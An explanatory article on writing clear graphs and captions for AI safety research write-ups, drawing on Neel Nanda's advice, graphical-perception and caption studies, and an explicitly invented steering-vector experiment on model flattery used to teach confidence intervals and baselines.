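# Clear, captioned graphs in AI safety research write-ups

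## What does the advice ask for, and why put graphs first?

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, report their results in papers, blog posts and, when they are new to the field, application tasks for training programmes. Several mentors give newcomers much the same advice about all of these write-ups. They recommend picking the few results that matter and putting each one in a graph that a stranger can read, with a caption that explains what the graph shows and what to conclude. They also recommend starting on these figures (graphs or diagrams with their captions) before the prose and giving them a large share of the writing time, because many readers will look at little else.

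Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has set out this advice in detail. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described mechanistic interpretability as working out what a model is doing, and how and why, from the numbers inside it rather than from the text it returns. Those numbers come from training and not from a programmer, so researchers have to investigate a finished model to understand how it works. Nanda's own work now extends beyond this definition. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile for prospective applicants, he also uses simpler methods that don't involve the model's internals, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer and intervening on it.

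### The application task

Nanda takes on new researchers through MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs them with mentors. MATS has 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, and Nanda has worked with about 60 of its scholars. Applicants to his group, which MATS calls a stream, must do some research and write it up.

In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up that opened with a short executive summary of the question, main results and conclusions. They could spend up to two hours beyond the limit on the summary. He told them not to rush the write-up, because he values communication skill, and he listed clear writing among the things he looks for, along with taste in problems, technical skill and scepticism. They could use language models for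 both prose and code, though he warned that he would reject documents that read like machine-made slop. About 32 people would go on to a five-week online phase, and about eight of those would spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, working in pairs towards a paper.

In a comment on an earlier cohort, which appears in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda said his admissions relied heavily on a work task, with no interviews. An applicant therefore has to convince one reader, who has many competing documents to read, without a conversation to clear up misunderstandings.

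The next round had the same structure. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025) gave a deadline of 23 December 2025, an online phase from 2 February to 6 March 2026 for about 32 people, and an in-person phase from 1 June to 21 August for about eight. The notice doesn't give hours for the task, so it is safest to treat the budget of 12 to 20 hours as a rule of the August 2025 round. MATS as a whole has since moved on to its Winter 2027 cohort, which runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and closed to general applications on 6 September 2026. Applicants to its empirical track take standard assessments, which can include a coding test of three to five hours, before mentors review them. Mentors may then set work tests, which vary by stream.

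### A quarter of the time on figures

Nanda's public guide to writing full machine learning (ML) papers, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), recommends spending comparable amounts of time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else. He reasons that the number of people who read a part, multiplied by the time each of them spends on it, is about the same for all four.

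Some made-up numbers show how that could happen. Suppose 1,000 people read an abstract for one minute each, 250 read the introduction for four minutes, 200 study the figures for five, and 20 work through the rest for 50. Each part then receives 1,000 minutes of attention. The rule matches this split, though it looks lopsided by page count. A 200-word abstract and a handful of graphs each get as many hours of the author's time as the methods, results, discussion and appendices combined.

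Nanda adds that he is "only half joking". He says in a footnote that, by the same logic, the title deserves a fifth of the author's time, but he hasn't found a productive way to spend that time.

Nanda bases the rule on experience and gives no reader counts or timings. When he wrote the guide, he had supervised more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability. He expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of machine learning, though he isn't sure. He also says he isn't claiming to follow the advice himself. Equal attention from readers would justify equal effort only if an extra hour improved every part by the same amount, and an hour on a muddled main graph probably does more good than an hour on an abstract that already works. Still, he complains that people treat writing as an afterthought and leave it to the last minute, and even a fairly inaccurate rule can correct a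 mistake that large.

Other interpretability researchers describe readers similarly. Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a paper-writing lesson from an interpretability course, presents a "readership pyramid" in which many people glance at the title, a moderate number skim the abstract, a moderate number look at the figures and captions, and few read every word. The lesson compares the setting to a crowded marketplace and recommends that the figures and captions tell the main story without help from the text. Nanda places figures a step below the abstract, saying that many people read the abstract but only some read the introduction or skim the figures. Neither source gives numbers for these groups, so the difference matters little.

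They differ more over the few people who read everything. Bau Lab calls these the most important readers because they include the reviewers who decide whether a conference accepts the paper. Nanda counts them only as the audience for the last quarter of the work. A student who needs a publication has good reason to give them more weight than he does, and so does anyone whose result other people will try to reproduce. For a blog post, which has no reviewers, his weighting seems closer to right. The applicant's case is unusual because the same person skims the document and judges it.

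### What the author can no longer see

Skimming does more harm because readers don't know what the author knows, and authors find this hard to keep in mind. Nanda calls this problem the illusion of transparency, psychologists' term for people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking. After months on a project, an author sees the main result in a line labelled "layer 14, patched", but a reader who has jumped to the figure from the abstract won't know what the line shows.

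This is a bigger problem for figures than for prose, because a skimming reader reaches the figures without having read the definitions. One example is Nanda's own work on "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and apparently suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Nanda and his colleagues had worked out the whole algorithm that one tiny network used for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock). Few readers had seen anyone reverse-engineer a network before, there were no standard methods to point to, and the paper had to explain both the algorithm and the reasons to believe in it. Nanda writes that a good diagram was critical to explaining the algorithm.

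Nanda recommends getting extensive feedback from other people. Rereading one's own draft helps little, because the author still has all the context. An author can describe the project to someone and ask them to repeat it back, or swap papers with another author.

### Claims, then graphs, then prose

In Nanda's order of work, the author drafts the graphs before the prose, but after choosing the claims and outlining the paper. The author first compresses the project into one to three claims, each supported by one to three key experiments, and asks how the evidence could be true and the claim false. The author then outlines the introduction in bullet points, followed by the whole paper, planning the figures but not yet making them. Next, the author collects the key results, drafts the figures, and turns the outline into prose. The author polishes the figures at the end, along with everything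 else.

Drafting graphs first makes sense because it takes little work and tests whether the evidence supports a claim. At this stage, Nanda advises authors to ask whether their results convincingly support their story and what is missing. A researcher who notices early that the chart lacks the key comparison can still run the experiment, but after writing eight pages they will be tempted to word the paper to avoid the gap. Mentors also find outlines and drafts easier to criticise than dense finished text.

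Starting from the claim also carries a risk. Someone who already knows what a graph is meant to show can choose the data, the scale or the examples until it shows that. Nanda warns that looking for a good narrative tempts people to ignore contradictory results, and he wants them to spend a good part of their time attacking their own story. Starting from the claim provides no such check, so researchers have to add it themselves.

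Nanda advises authors to begin each figure by asking exactly what one conclusion a reader should draw from it. The answer determines both how to draw the figure and what to write in the caption. He wants captions to give context, the intended interpretation and the key technical detail, so that ideally a reader could understand everything from the figure and caption alone, which he concedes is ambitious. The guide doesn't limit captions to one line per plot, and a single line would rarely hold all of that. *Common Research Advice 2: Say Precisely What You Want to Say* similarly suggests pointing out the relevant part of a figure in its caption or, better still, making the claim visible in the figure itself.

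### An invented experiment

A small example makes the advice easier to try out. Nobody ran the experiment that follows, and all of its numbers are invented.

A team wants to stop a language model from flattering users, which here means agreeing with false claims because users would like to hear them. The researchers ask the model questions and count how many of its answers are flattering but false. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The team's new method is to add another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, in this case away from flattery. A common way to make a steering vector is to average the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtract their average over examples of the opposite behaviour.

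The team tests four conditions, each on its own random sample of 200 questions.

| Condition | What the team does | Flattering but false answers | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Leaves the model as it is | 124 of 200 | 62% | 55% to 69% |
| Random vector | Adds a random vector to the activations | 118 of 200 | 59% | 52% to 66% |
| System prompt | Gives the model a standing written instruction not to flatter | 50 of 200 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
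| Steering vector | Adds the steering vector to the activations | 36 of 200 | 18% | 13% to 23% |

The system prompt is the baseline, meaning the simpler or standard method against which researchers compare a new one. Nanda regards missing baselines as a common fault, especially in fields like his own. Authors show that a technique gets decent results, which supports only the weak claim that it works at all, when they should show that it beats what people would otherwise have used. Without the system prompt in this table, the steering vector's reduction in flattery from 62% to 18% would look impressive, but its advantage over a written instruction is seven percentage points. The random vector is included to test whether any disturbance of the activations would have reduced the flattery, and it barely lowered the rate, to 59%.

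The last column is there because another 200 questions would have given slightly different shares. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share *p* measured on *n* questions, a standard approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 200, the square root is about 0.027, so the steering vector's interval is 18% plus or minus 5.3 points. The team would draw this on a graph as an error bar, a line that shows uncertainty or spread. Some authors draw the 95% interval and others draw the standard error (the square root above, which would make the bar about half as long), so the team has to specify in the caption which one the bar shows.

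The uncertainty in the seven-point gap combines the uncertainty in both shares, because the samples are separate. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200), or about eight points. The 95% interval for the steering vector's advantage is therefore about −1 to 15 points, which includes zero. The team has good evidence that its vector cuts flattery sharply, but not yet that it does so better than a written instruction.

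## How do you turn a result into a graph a stranger can read?

The first step is to write down the conclusion the graph has to bring out. The team behind the flattery experiment might write that steering cuts flattering false answers from 62% to 18%, but hasn't clearly beaten a written instruction. Their table has every number the graph needs, and software could plot it in seconds, but in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda warns against doing only that.

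### Choose the comparison

That sentence makes two claims, and the team needs all four conditions to support them, so all four belong in the graph. Any breakdown of the results by question topic belongs somewhere else.

Some of the work of comparison comes before any plotting. The team gave each condition its own questions, which left the interval for steering's advantage too wide to exclude zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Hard questions then tend to hurt both systems, and much of the noise cancels. The standard error of the difference becomes

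√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Had the team done this and found the same shares with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would have been 5.7 points instead of about eight. The interval would have run from about 1 to 13 points, and the team could have said that steering won. The best graph of that result would plot the difference itself, because the error bars on the two separate shares would look the same as before.

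### Choose the visual form

William Cleveland and Robert McGill, statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted a firmer basis for this choice than taste. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the visual judgments people make when they read numbers off a graph, from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that aren't lined up
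3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

Cleveland and McGill based their ranking on psychophysics and their own trials, then tested parts of it. In one experiment, people compared two marked values in bar charts with five different layouts. In some layouts they could compare positions along a shared axis, while in others they had to compare the lengths of stacked bar segments that started at different heights. The smaller value in each of the ten pairs was between 17.8% and 82.5% of the larger. Another experiment compared bar charts with pie charts. The results supported the parts of the ranking they tested, and Cleveland and McGill proposed replacing bars and pies with dot charts, which mark each value with a dot on a common scale.

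Later work has mostly confirmed the top of the list. *An experiment in graphical perception* tested six judgments and again found that people judged position most accurately, then length, then angle and slope, then area. It also found that the distance between two objects affected accuracy, which is a reason to put the steering vector next to the system prompt. According to *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the 1984 proportion judgments with online participants in 2010 and confirmed the findings.

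Lee and colleagues then tested 105 people on marks without axes or gridlines. People read values most accurately from a marked point on a line, ahead of length. Tilt was statistically equivalent to the marked point, which the 1984 order wouldn't predict. People read area poorly but were best at spotting an odd item by its area in a display shown for a tenth of a second, although other cues in the images may have helped. Each person made only two accuracy judgments per type of mark, so the smaller differences between marks are uncertain. The ranking is for reading values, and a designer who wants one point to stand out may need a different ranking.

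Dots on one scale are the obvious choice for four percentages. A line would suit an ordered variable such as steering strength, but its slope would have no meaning between unordered conditions such as "random vector" and "system prompt".

Heatmaps show numbers as coloured cells, so readers have to judge values by colour, the least accurate judgment on the list. They are useful when there are hundreds of values and the pattern matters more than any one of them, as often happens in interpretability. For values that start at zero and go up, Nanda recommends a scale that is white at zero and dark at the maximum, such as "blues" in the plotting library Plotly. If values have both signs and zero is a meaningful neutral point, he recommends a two-colour scale with white at zero, such as the red-to-blue "RdBu".

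On a heatmap of changes, white should mark zero, but plotting software can easily put it elsewhere. Suppose a team maps the change in flattery for many layers and steering strengths, and the changes run from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 4. If the software puts white in the middle of that range, white will mark a fall of 20 points. A 20-point improvement will then look like no effect, and a cell with no effect will look strongly coloured. To prevent this, the team has to set white to zero by hand.

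### Label it, scale it, and point at something

A graph of the flattery experiment could be accurate and still be poor. It might show two bars, one red and one green, labelled `base` and `resid_L14_a8` after variables in the code, on an axis called "score". One bar reaches 0.62 and the other 0.18. A stranger couldn't tell what the score measures or whether a low one is good. They also wouldn't learn that a written instruction scores 0.25, or that another 200 questions might move either bar by several points.

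Here is a better version, drawn in plain text:

```
Untreated model                                     |--o--|  62%
Random vector                                     |---o--|  59%
System prompt                     |--o--|  25%
STEERING VECTOR               |==O==|  18%
                        +---------+---------+---------+---------+
                        0        20        40        60        80
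                        Flattering but false answers (% of questions)

                        Bars: 95% confidence intervals, 200 questions each
```

The axis label gives the quantity and its unit. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper*, Michael Black insists that his students do this so that nobody has to search for the units or guess them. All four rows share one scale, which a second panel for another model should also use.

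A graph is easier for a stranger to read when its labels are written in full and placed beside the data. In *What are figures for and how do I compose them?*, a guide for computer-graphics researchers, Deschaintre advises against abbreviations and ambiguous labels because they send readers back and forth between figure and caption. A separate legend similarly makes readers look back and forth between it and the data. On a line graph, the author can usually write each name at the end of its line and use a legend only when the line ends are too close together to label.

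Nanda suggests emphasising the one important line by making it dark and the others pale, or by giving all the others the same colour. The text version uses capitals and heavier strokes instead. But if the team fades the system prompt line so much that readers overlook it, they will miss the comparison they need to judge the claim. Nanda also advises against using red and green to convey key information because, by his figure, 4% of people are red-green colourblind. Labelling the lines directly also helps those readers.

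The next step is to check the graph at its final size, which people often skip because it looked fine on a large monitor. If a figure is drawn 16 cm wide with 10-point labels, the labels shrink to about 5.5 points in an 8.7 cm column. Deschaintre avoids this by measuring the column first and building the figure at that width, with labels at 8 points, sub-labels at 7 and nothing below 6. He exports to a vector format, which stays sharp when a reader zooms in. In *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, Chandan Singh asks for text close to the size of the paper's own, which is usually larger than Deschaintre's labels. The best test to remember is probably Black's, that text should be readable without zooming.

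### Draw the uncertainty

The error bars in the graph are the 95% intervals from the team's table. They extend 6.7 percentage points either side of the share for the untreated model, 6.8 for the random vector, 6.0 for the system prompt and 5.3 for the steering vector. Every sample has 200 questions, but the bars differ in length because *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula is largest when the share *p* is 50%. To halve the length of a bar, the team would need four times as many questions.

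Miller is the usual starting point for this calculation and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, but few people do. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over large samples roughly follow a bell curve. When samples are small, the formula gives error bars that are too short. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true values and found that at 100 questions the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails outright when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 180 of its tests, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.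 *LatentMD* (2026) cites this example to explain why it uses the Wilson interval, which gives 97.9% to 100%.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, along with Bayesian methods, pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) sets out the formula, which amounts to

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

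For the steering vector, the Wilson interval is 13.3% to 23.9%, against 12.7% to 23.3% from the simple formula, a difference too small to see on a printed graph. But with 20 questions and no flattering answers, the simple formula's error bar would have zero length, while Wilson's would reach 16%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Wilson's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the target but fell to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Arawjo's own software doesn't report statistics on fewer than 15 items. Still, Wilson takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it by default.

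A better formula can't make up for a sample whose questions resemble each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school maths questions made by changing the details in templates. When 100 questions came from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Ordinary error bars stayed the same length, so the share of bars that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. A rough correction multiplies the bar by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between questions from the same template, about 0.74 in Qiu's data. If the flattery team had written 20 templates with ten variants each, and the variants were as correlated as Qiu's, the steering vector's bar would grow from 5.3 points either way to about 15.

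The author also has to decide what the error bars should cover. A checklist for paper authors, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), includes stating which source of variation the bars capture and how they were calculated. The flattery bars cover variation from which questions happened to be drawn. They don't cover variation from building the steering vector with different examples, or grading mistakes, which matter if another language model decided which answers counted as flattering. Arawjo found that statistical tests run directly on such a judge's scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters.

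### How much to take away

Much of the advice to keep graphs plain draws on Edward Tufte's 1983 book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*. Tufte defines the data-ink ratio as the share of a graphic's ink that presents data, and he wants designers to raise it, within reason, by erasing ink that adds no information. A dot shows its height once, while Tufte points out that an ordinary shaded bar with a number on top shows its height in six separate ways, including its left edge, its right edge and its shading.

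Tufte uses "chartjunk" for ink that tells the reader nothing new, such as shimmering hatching, heavy grids, and graphs designed mainly to show off decoration. Singh's similar rules for machine-learning plots are to remove the top and right borders, and to remove gridlines unless readers need precise values. Tufte's data-ink ratio, the share of a graph's ink that shows data, works badly as a score to maximise, because an axis title adds ink and no data, yet a stranger needs it to understand the graph. The ratio is more useful during editing, as a reminder to check what each element tells the reader.

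In *Useful Junk?* (2010), Scott Bateman and colleagues found evidence that decoration doesn't always get in the way of understanding a chart. They showed 20 people heavily illustrated charts by the graphic artist Nigel Holmes and plain versions of the same charts. People described both kinds about equally accurately, and two to three weeks later they remembered the illustrated ones better.

The study justifies little decoration in a research paper, though. It had only twenty participants, and its charts were simple ones with few values, drawn by a professional whose pictures fitted their subjects. It doesn't show whether a drawing would help or hurt someone comparing four conditions and their error bars. People can also remember a chart without having judged its evidence well. The graph of results can stay plain. If decoration does benefit researchers, it is more plausibly in the explanatory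 diagram that Nanda likes as a paper's first figure, something eye-catching enough to open a social-media thread.

### One message or many

Nanda thinks authors can often fit a fair amount of information into one graph by using the size, shape and colour of markers to show extra variables. Singh wants each figure to have a single message and no distractions, and would split a figure that makes several points. Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, agrees with Singh and considers a figure too complicated if no single sentence can describe its takeaway.

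The two positions are closer than they look, because Nanda also starts from what the reader should take away. A graph can show five variables and still have one message. Suppose the flattery team finds that stronger steering reduces flattery but also makes the model worse at ordinary questions. A scatterplot of flattery against accuracy, with a different marker shape for each method, shows the trade-off at once. Nanda's approach is better here, because two separate charts would leave readers to match up the points themselves, and most wouldn't bother.

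Suppose instead that the team uses marker size to show the layer at which it added the vector. Which layer works best is a separate question and should have its own figure. Area is also a poor way to show a number that readers need to judge accurately. The two most important quantities should go on the axes, and colour and shape work well for categories. Cleveland and McGill left hue out of their ranking because hues have no single natural order from small to large.

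Tufte's small multiples can often replace a crowded graph. They are a series of small graphs with the same design and scales, in which only one variable changes from panel to panel. If the team tested six models, six small flattery graphs, one per model, would be far easier to read than one graph with 24 rows. A page limit pushes authors of conference papers towards dense figures, whereas a blog post or an application task has room for a second graph.

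### When a coding agent draws the graph

Researchers can now give much of this procedure to an AI coding agent, along with written rules. In January 2026, Maksym Andriushchenko (max-andr, 2026) shared a file of such rules on GitHub, the *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, which draws on public advice from Nanda and three other researchers. Its figure rules have the agent ask what readers should take away, consider emphasising the most important line, use colourblind-friendly colours, and make tick labels at least as large as the paper's text. They repeat Nanda's heatmap scales almost word for word.

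An agent that follows these rules will probably produce a tidy graph, but the numbers in it may still be wrong. The figure rules don't mention error bars, although the file's separate advice on statistics mentions noise and sample size. They also don't require checking the plotted values against the raw data. Suppose the agent's script discards 20 of the 200 steering-vector answers because it can't parse them, and none of those 20 counted as flattering. The graph will look just as polished, but it will show 20% (36 of 180) instead of the correct 18% (36 of 200).

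The author should count at least one condition by hand from the saved answers, confirm that every denominator is 200, and read the line of code that computes the intervals. Keeping the script also helps, because a co-author can then redraw the graph from the raw results. A Columbia computer-science group sets a broader standard in its *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, which requires members to know their code and experiments well enough to answer a labmate's reasonable first follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. For a graph, that question is quite likely to be about what the error bars show.

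## What should the caption say?

The caption should give the details that a reader new to the experiment can't get from the graph. A well-drawn graph of the flattery experiment shows that the steering vector scored 18% and the system prompt 25%. Its caption should add whether the team thinks that gap is real, whether all four conditions used the same questions, and how many models the team tested.

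An author can use a caption to state the takeaway, say what the graph plots, define the symbols and error bars, give the sample size and conditions, and warn of a limit. Few authors forget to say what they plotted, but many leave out the takeaway. Lawrence Chan, who often comments on junior researchers' drafts, describes how this happens. Chan reads a section with many paragraphs and five to ten figures, can't find the point, and asks the author what it is. The author gives a short, clear answer, and Chan suggests writing that down. Some authors don't know their point yet, but about half already know it and haven't written it down.

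An easy way to start a caption is to show the graph to a colleague, answer the question "what am I meant to see?" out loud, and write down the answer as the first sentence.

### Check what the numbers allow

Asked that question, the flattery team might well answer "steering beats prompting", which their data don't support. The earlier calculation for separate samples, applied to the random vector as well, gives these results in percentage points:

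| Steering vector (18%) against | Gap | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (25%) | 7 | 1.96 × √(0.1875/200 + 0.1476/200) = 8.0 | −1 to 15 |
| Random vector (59%) | 41 | 1.96 × √(0.2419/200 + 0.1476/200) = 8.6 | 32 to 50 |

The team can write in the caption that the steering vector reduced flattery far more than a random vector did. They can't write that steering and a written instruction work equally well, because the interval for the difference between them includes an advantage of 15 points as well as zero. People often mistake an interval that includes zero for evidence that two methods are equal. A new test with more questions might show whether one works better.

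### One caption and three opinions about it

Here is a caption that claims only this much:

> **Steering cuts flattery far more than a random vector does, but hasn't clearly beaten a system prompt.** The graph shows the share of one model's answers that were flattering but false in four conditions, each tested on a separate random sample of 200 questions. Dots show observed shares and bars show 95% confidence intervals. Steering's share is 41 percentage points below the random vector's (95% interval 32 to 50) and 7 points below the system prompt's (−1 to 15).

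A caption with only the sentence in bold suits a reader who is skimming, and writing it forces the author to decide what the graph is for. But it leaves out the sample size and the meaning of the bars, so a sceptical reader has to search the text for them. Chan also warns that if one sentence covers everything in a figure, the author has probably cut too much from the figure, or could have just written the sentence.

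Nanda expects the most from a caption because he would like the figure and caption to make sense on their own. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he advises that if the caption has no room to explain how to interpret the figure, it should at least tell readers where in the text to look.

Chandan Singh would keep only the two sentences in the middle. His rule in *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* is that captions should only describe the data, and the main text should explain what the results mean for the paper. Singh offers his list as opinions and doesn't argue for this one, but there is a good case for it. Readers can look at the data before they read the author's interpretation, and the main text has room to qualify that interpretation. The author also avoids making the same point twice. But anyone who reads only the figures will miss the interpretation.

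The line between description and interpretation isn't always clear, either. "Steering had the lowest share, 18%" describes the data, and "steering is the best way to stop flattery" interprets them. "Steering cuts flattery far more than a random vector does" is somewhere in between, because it is a causal claim but the experiment tested it directly. An author who likes Singh's rule could probably accept a first sentence like this if it stays close to the measurements.

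Putting the takeaway first and the details after it mostly satisfies all three, but it takes more space. The caption above has 73 words, and its first sentence has 17. At nine words to a line, as in a two-column paper, that is about nine lines instead of two, so six such captions would add about 40 lines. The caption still doesn't quite stand alone, because it doesn't explain that the system prompt contains an instruction not to flatter, or that the team adds the vectors to the model's activations. Explaining both would take about 20 more words. Authors who are short of space can move the note about error bars into the graph, or cut sentences from the main text that repeat the caption. In a blog post or an application task, 73 words is a small addition, and the fuller version seems clearly better.

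### Readers notice the graph's own message

The most direct evidence about captions comes from Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021), in *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*. They used 43 single-line graphs. They built 27 to cover a range of trends, peaks and dips, and took the other 16 from sources such as the *Washington Post* and Wikipedia. First, 219 people drew boxes around the three features that stood out most, with about five people looking at each graph.

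The researchers then wrote captions from fixed templates. Each caption described the graph's most prominent feature, its second or third most prominent, or a minor point that was neither a peak nor a turning point. On a graph of American mortgage rates, for example, a caption might describe the peak of 18.45% in 1981 or a slight rise between 1997 and 1999. Each caption had two versions, one of which added outside context, such as a cause. The researchers also tried a caption that only described the axes, and no caption at all, which made ten versions of every graph.

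Each person in a new group of 2,168 saw one version for as long as they liked. The graph and caption then disappeared, and the participants typed their takeaways.

People mentioned the second or third most prominent feature, or even a minor one, more often when the caption named it than when there was no caption. For the most prominent feature, the increase was statistically clear only on the synthetic graphs, probably because people tend to mention that feature anyway.

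When the caption named the second or third most prominent feature, people mentioned it more often than the most prominent one, although the difference was statistically clear in only two of four comparisons. When the caption named a minor point, people mostly reported the graph's most prominent feature instead. So an author has some freedom to direct readers' attention among a graph's prominent features, but can't rely on a caption to make them remember a minor one.

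When a caption included outside context, people were more likely to mention the feature it named. Such context is useful if the author knows the cause, but an untested explanation is better left out because it may make readers remember the result. Kim and colleagues also found no detectable difference between a caption that described only the axes and no caption at all. This counts against a very narrow reading of Singh's rule, though his readers would also have the main text, which these participants did not.

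The graph and the caption should stress the same feature. The flattery figure only partly does this. The big drop between the top two rows and the bottom two stands out in the graph, but the caveat in the caption concerns the small gap between the bottom two, which is the kind of feature readers overlook. Many would probably remember that steering works and forget that a written instruction might work just as well. The team could join those two rows with a bracket labeled "7 points (−1 to 15)" to show the caveat in the graph too.

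Kim and colleagues give a similar example, a graph of tourist numbers in Japan on which a steep rise from 2011 overshadows a dip in 2009. Zooming in on the earlier years and labelling the dip makes it stand out, though they warn that cropping a graph like this can mislead.

The study's participants were members of the public looking at charts with a single line. The researchers expect the findings to apply to bar charts and scatterplots, but didn't test this. A reviewer who knows the subject may also read a caption quite differently from the participants.

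### More text, and where to put it

A long caption may not put readers off. In a related test, Stokes, Setlur and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, asked 302 people to rank versions of nine graphs with different amounts of text. The version with the most annotations came first overall, even among people who generally preferred pictures to words. Only 15 people put the graph with no text first, while 42 preferred a paragraph with no graph. Stokes and Hearst (2022), in *Why More Text is (Often) Better*, analysed readers' reasons for such choices and found that they wanted context even if it made the graph somewhat less simple. They were also suspicious of anything that might be misleading.

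The second half of the experiment is more useful because it tested what people understood rather than what they liked. Stokes and colleagues showed people a graph with various pieces of text and asked for their takeaways. People were about twice as likely to repeat a description of the overall pattern when it was in the title as when it was next to a point on the line. They were 1.9 times as likely to repeat outside context when it was beside the point it explained as when it was in the title. Specific numbers also seemed to work better beside the data, but the interval for that effect started at 1.00, which would mean no effect. For the flattery figure, this suggests describing the large drop in the title or first sentence and labeling the bracket with the seven-point gap.

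Titles matter partly because people read them early. According to *An Analysis of Text Functions in Information Visualization* (2025), readers look at titles, labels and other text within about three seconds, usually before they examine the data.

In *Beyond Memorability*, Borkin, Bylinskii and colleagues (2015) showed 33 people about 100 graphics each, for ten seconds apiece, from a set of 393 taken from news sites, governments, infographic blogs and scientific journals. The participants later saw blurred copies of the graphics they had recognised and described them from memory. Three experts scored how well each description captured the content and message, from 0 to 3. Descriptions of graphics with titles averaged 1.90, and descriptions of those without averaged 1.30. People also recalled the message more often when the title stated it (for example, by giving the share of Americans who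 thought Mitt Romney had won a debate) than when the title was something like "Cities".

The difference between 1.90 and 1.30 exaggerates the effect of a title. The science figures had no titles, because journals use captions instead, and they also received the worst descriptions, averaging 1.24, but their subjects may have been harder. Comparing the science figures only with each other is fairer. Those that conveyed their main message in more than one way, for example with an explanatory label as well as the data, averaged 1.60, and the others averaged 1.19. But only 7% of the science figures did this, so the result is based on few examples.

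Borkin and colleagues also found that people looked at 76% of titles above a graphic and 63% of those below it. Captions in research papers usually go below the graph, so an author with space could also put a short version of the takeaway above it.

### Accurate titles can still slant

If readers remember a graph's title, they will remember it even when it is slanted. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, wrote opposing titles for the same graphs. One graph showed how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, both in total and as a share of their population. They gave it one title about the United States taking a lower percentage than Britain, Spain, Finland and Australia, and another about it taking more refugees than Britain, Italy, Russia and Finland combined. The titles changed what people took to be the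 graphs' message, yet people still considered the graphs impartial.

In a follow-up, *Trust and recall of information across varying degrees of title-visualization misalignment* (2019), Kong and colleagues tested larger mismatches between title and graph. Some titles stressed a different side of the story from the one the graph highlighted, and others contradicted the graph. More people noticed bias when the title contradicted the graph, but most still judged the graphs to be impartial. People's recollections of the message matched the title more often than the graph.

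This seems to conflict with the finding that readers ignore captions about minor features, but the experiments differed in several ways. Kong's team tested titles on political topics where both sides of the story mattered, while Kim's team tested captions under graphs and deliberately chose features that hardly stood out. A likely explanation is that text influences readers most when it states one of several plausible messages, and least when it describes something few people would consider a message.

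Research results often support several plausible messages. From the four shares in the flattery graph, one author could write "Steering cuts flattery by 71%", and another "A written instruction achieves 84% of steering's reduction". Both figures are correct for the observed shares (44/62 and 37/44), but they would leave readers with nearly opposite views of whether steering is worth the trouble. This is the best argument for Singh's caution about interpretation, and also a reason to name the strongest baseline in the takeaway sentence, because readers may not correct for its absence.

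The strength of the wording may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs*, participants saw a graph, did a demanding task to stop them rehearsing it, and answered questions about its values. Stronger wording in the title changed how they remembered the trend in some conditions but not in every experiment. Text may also affect some judgments more than others. *An Analysis of Text Functions in Information Visualization* describes a study in which text changed how people perceived a graph but had minimal effect on the predictions they made from it.

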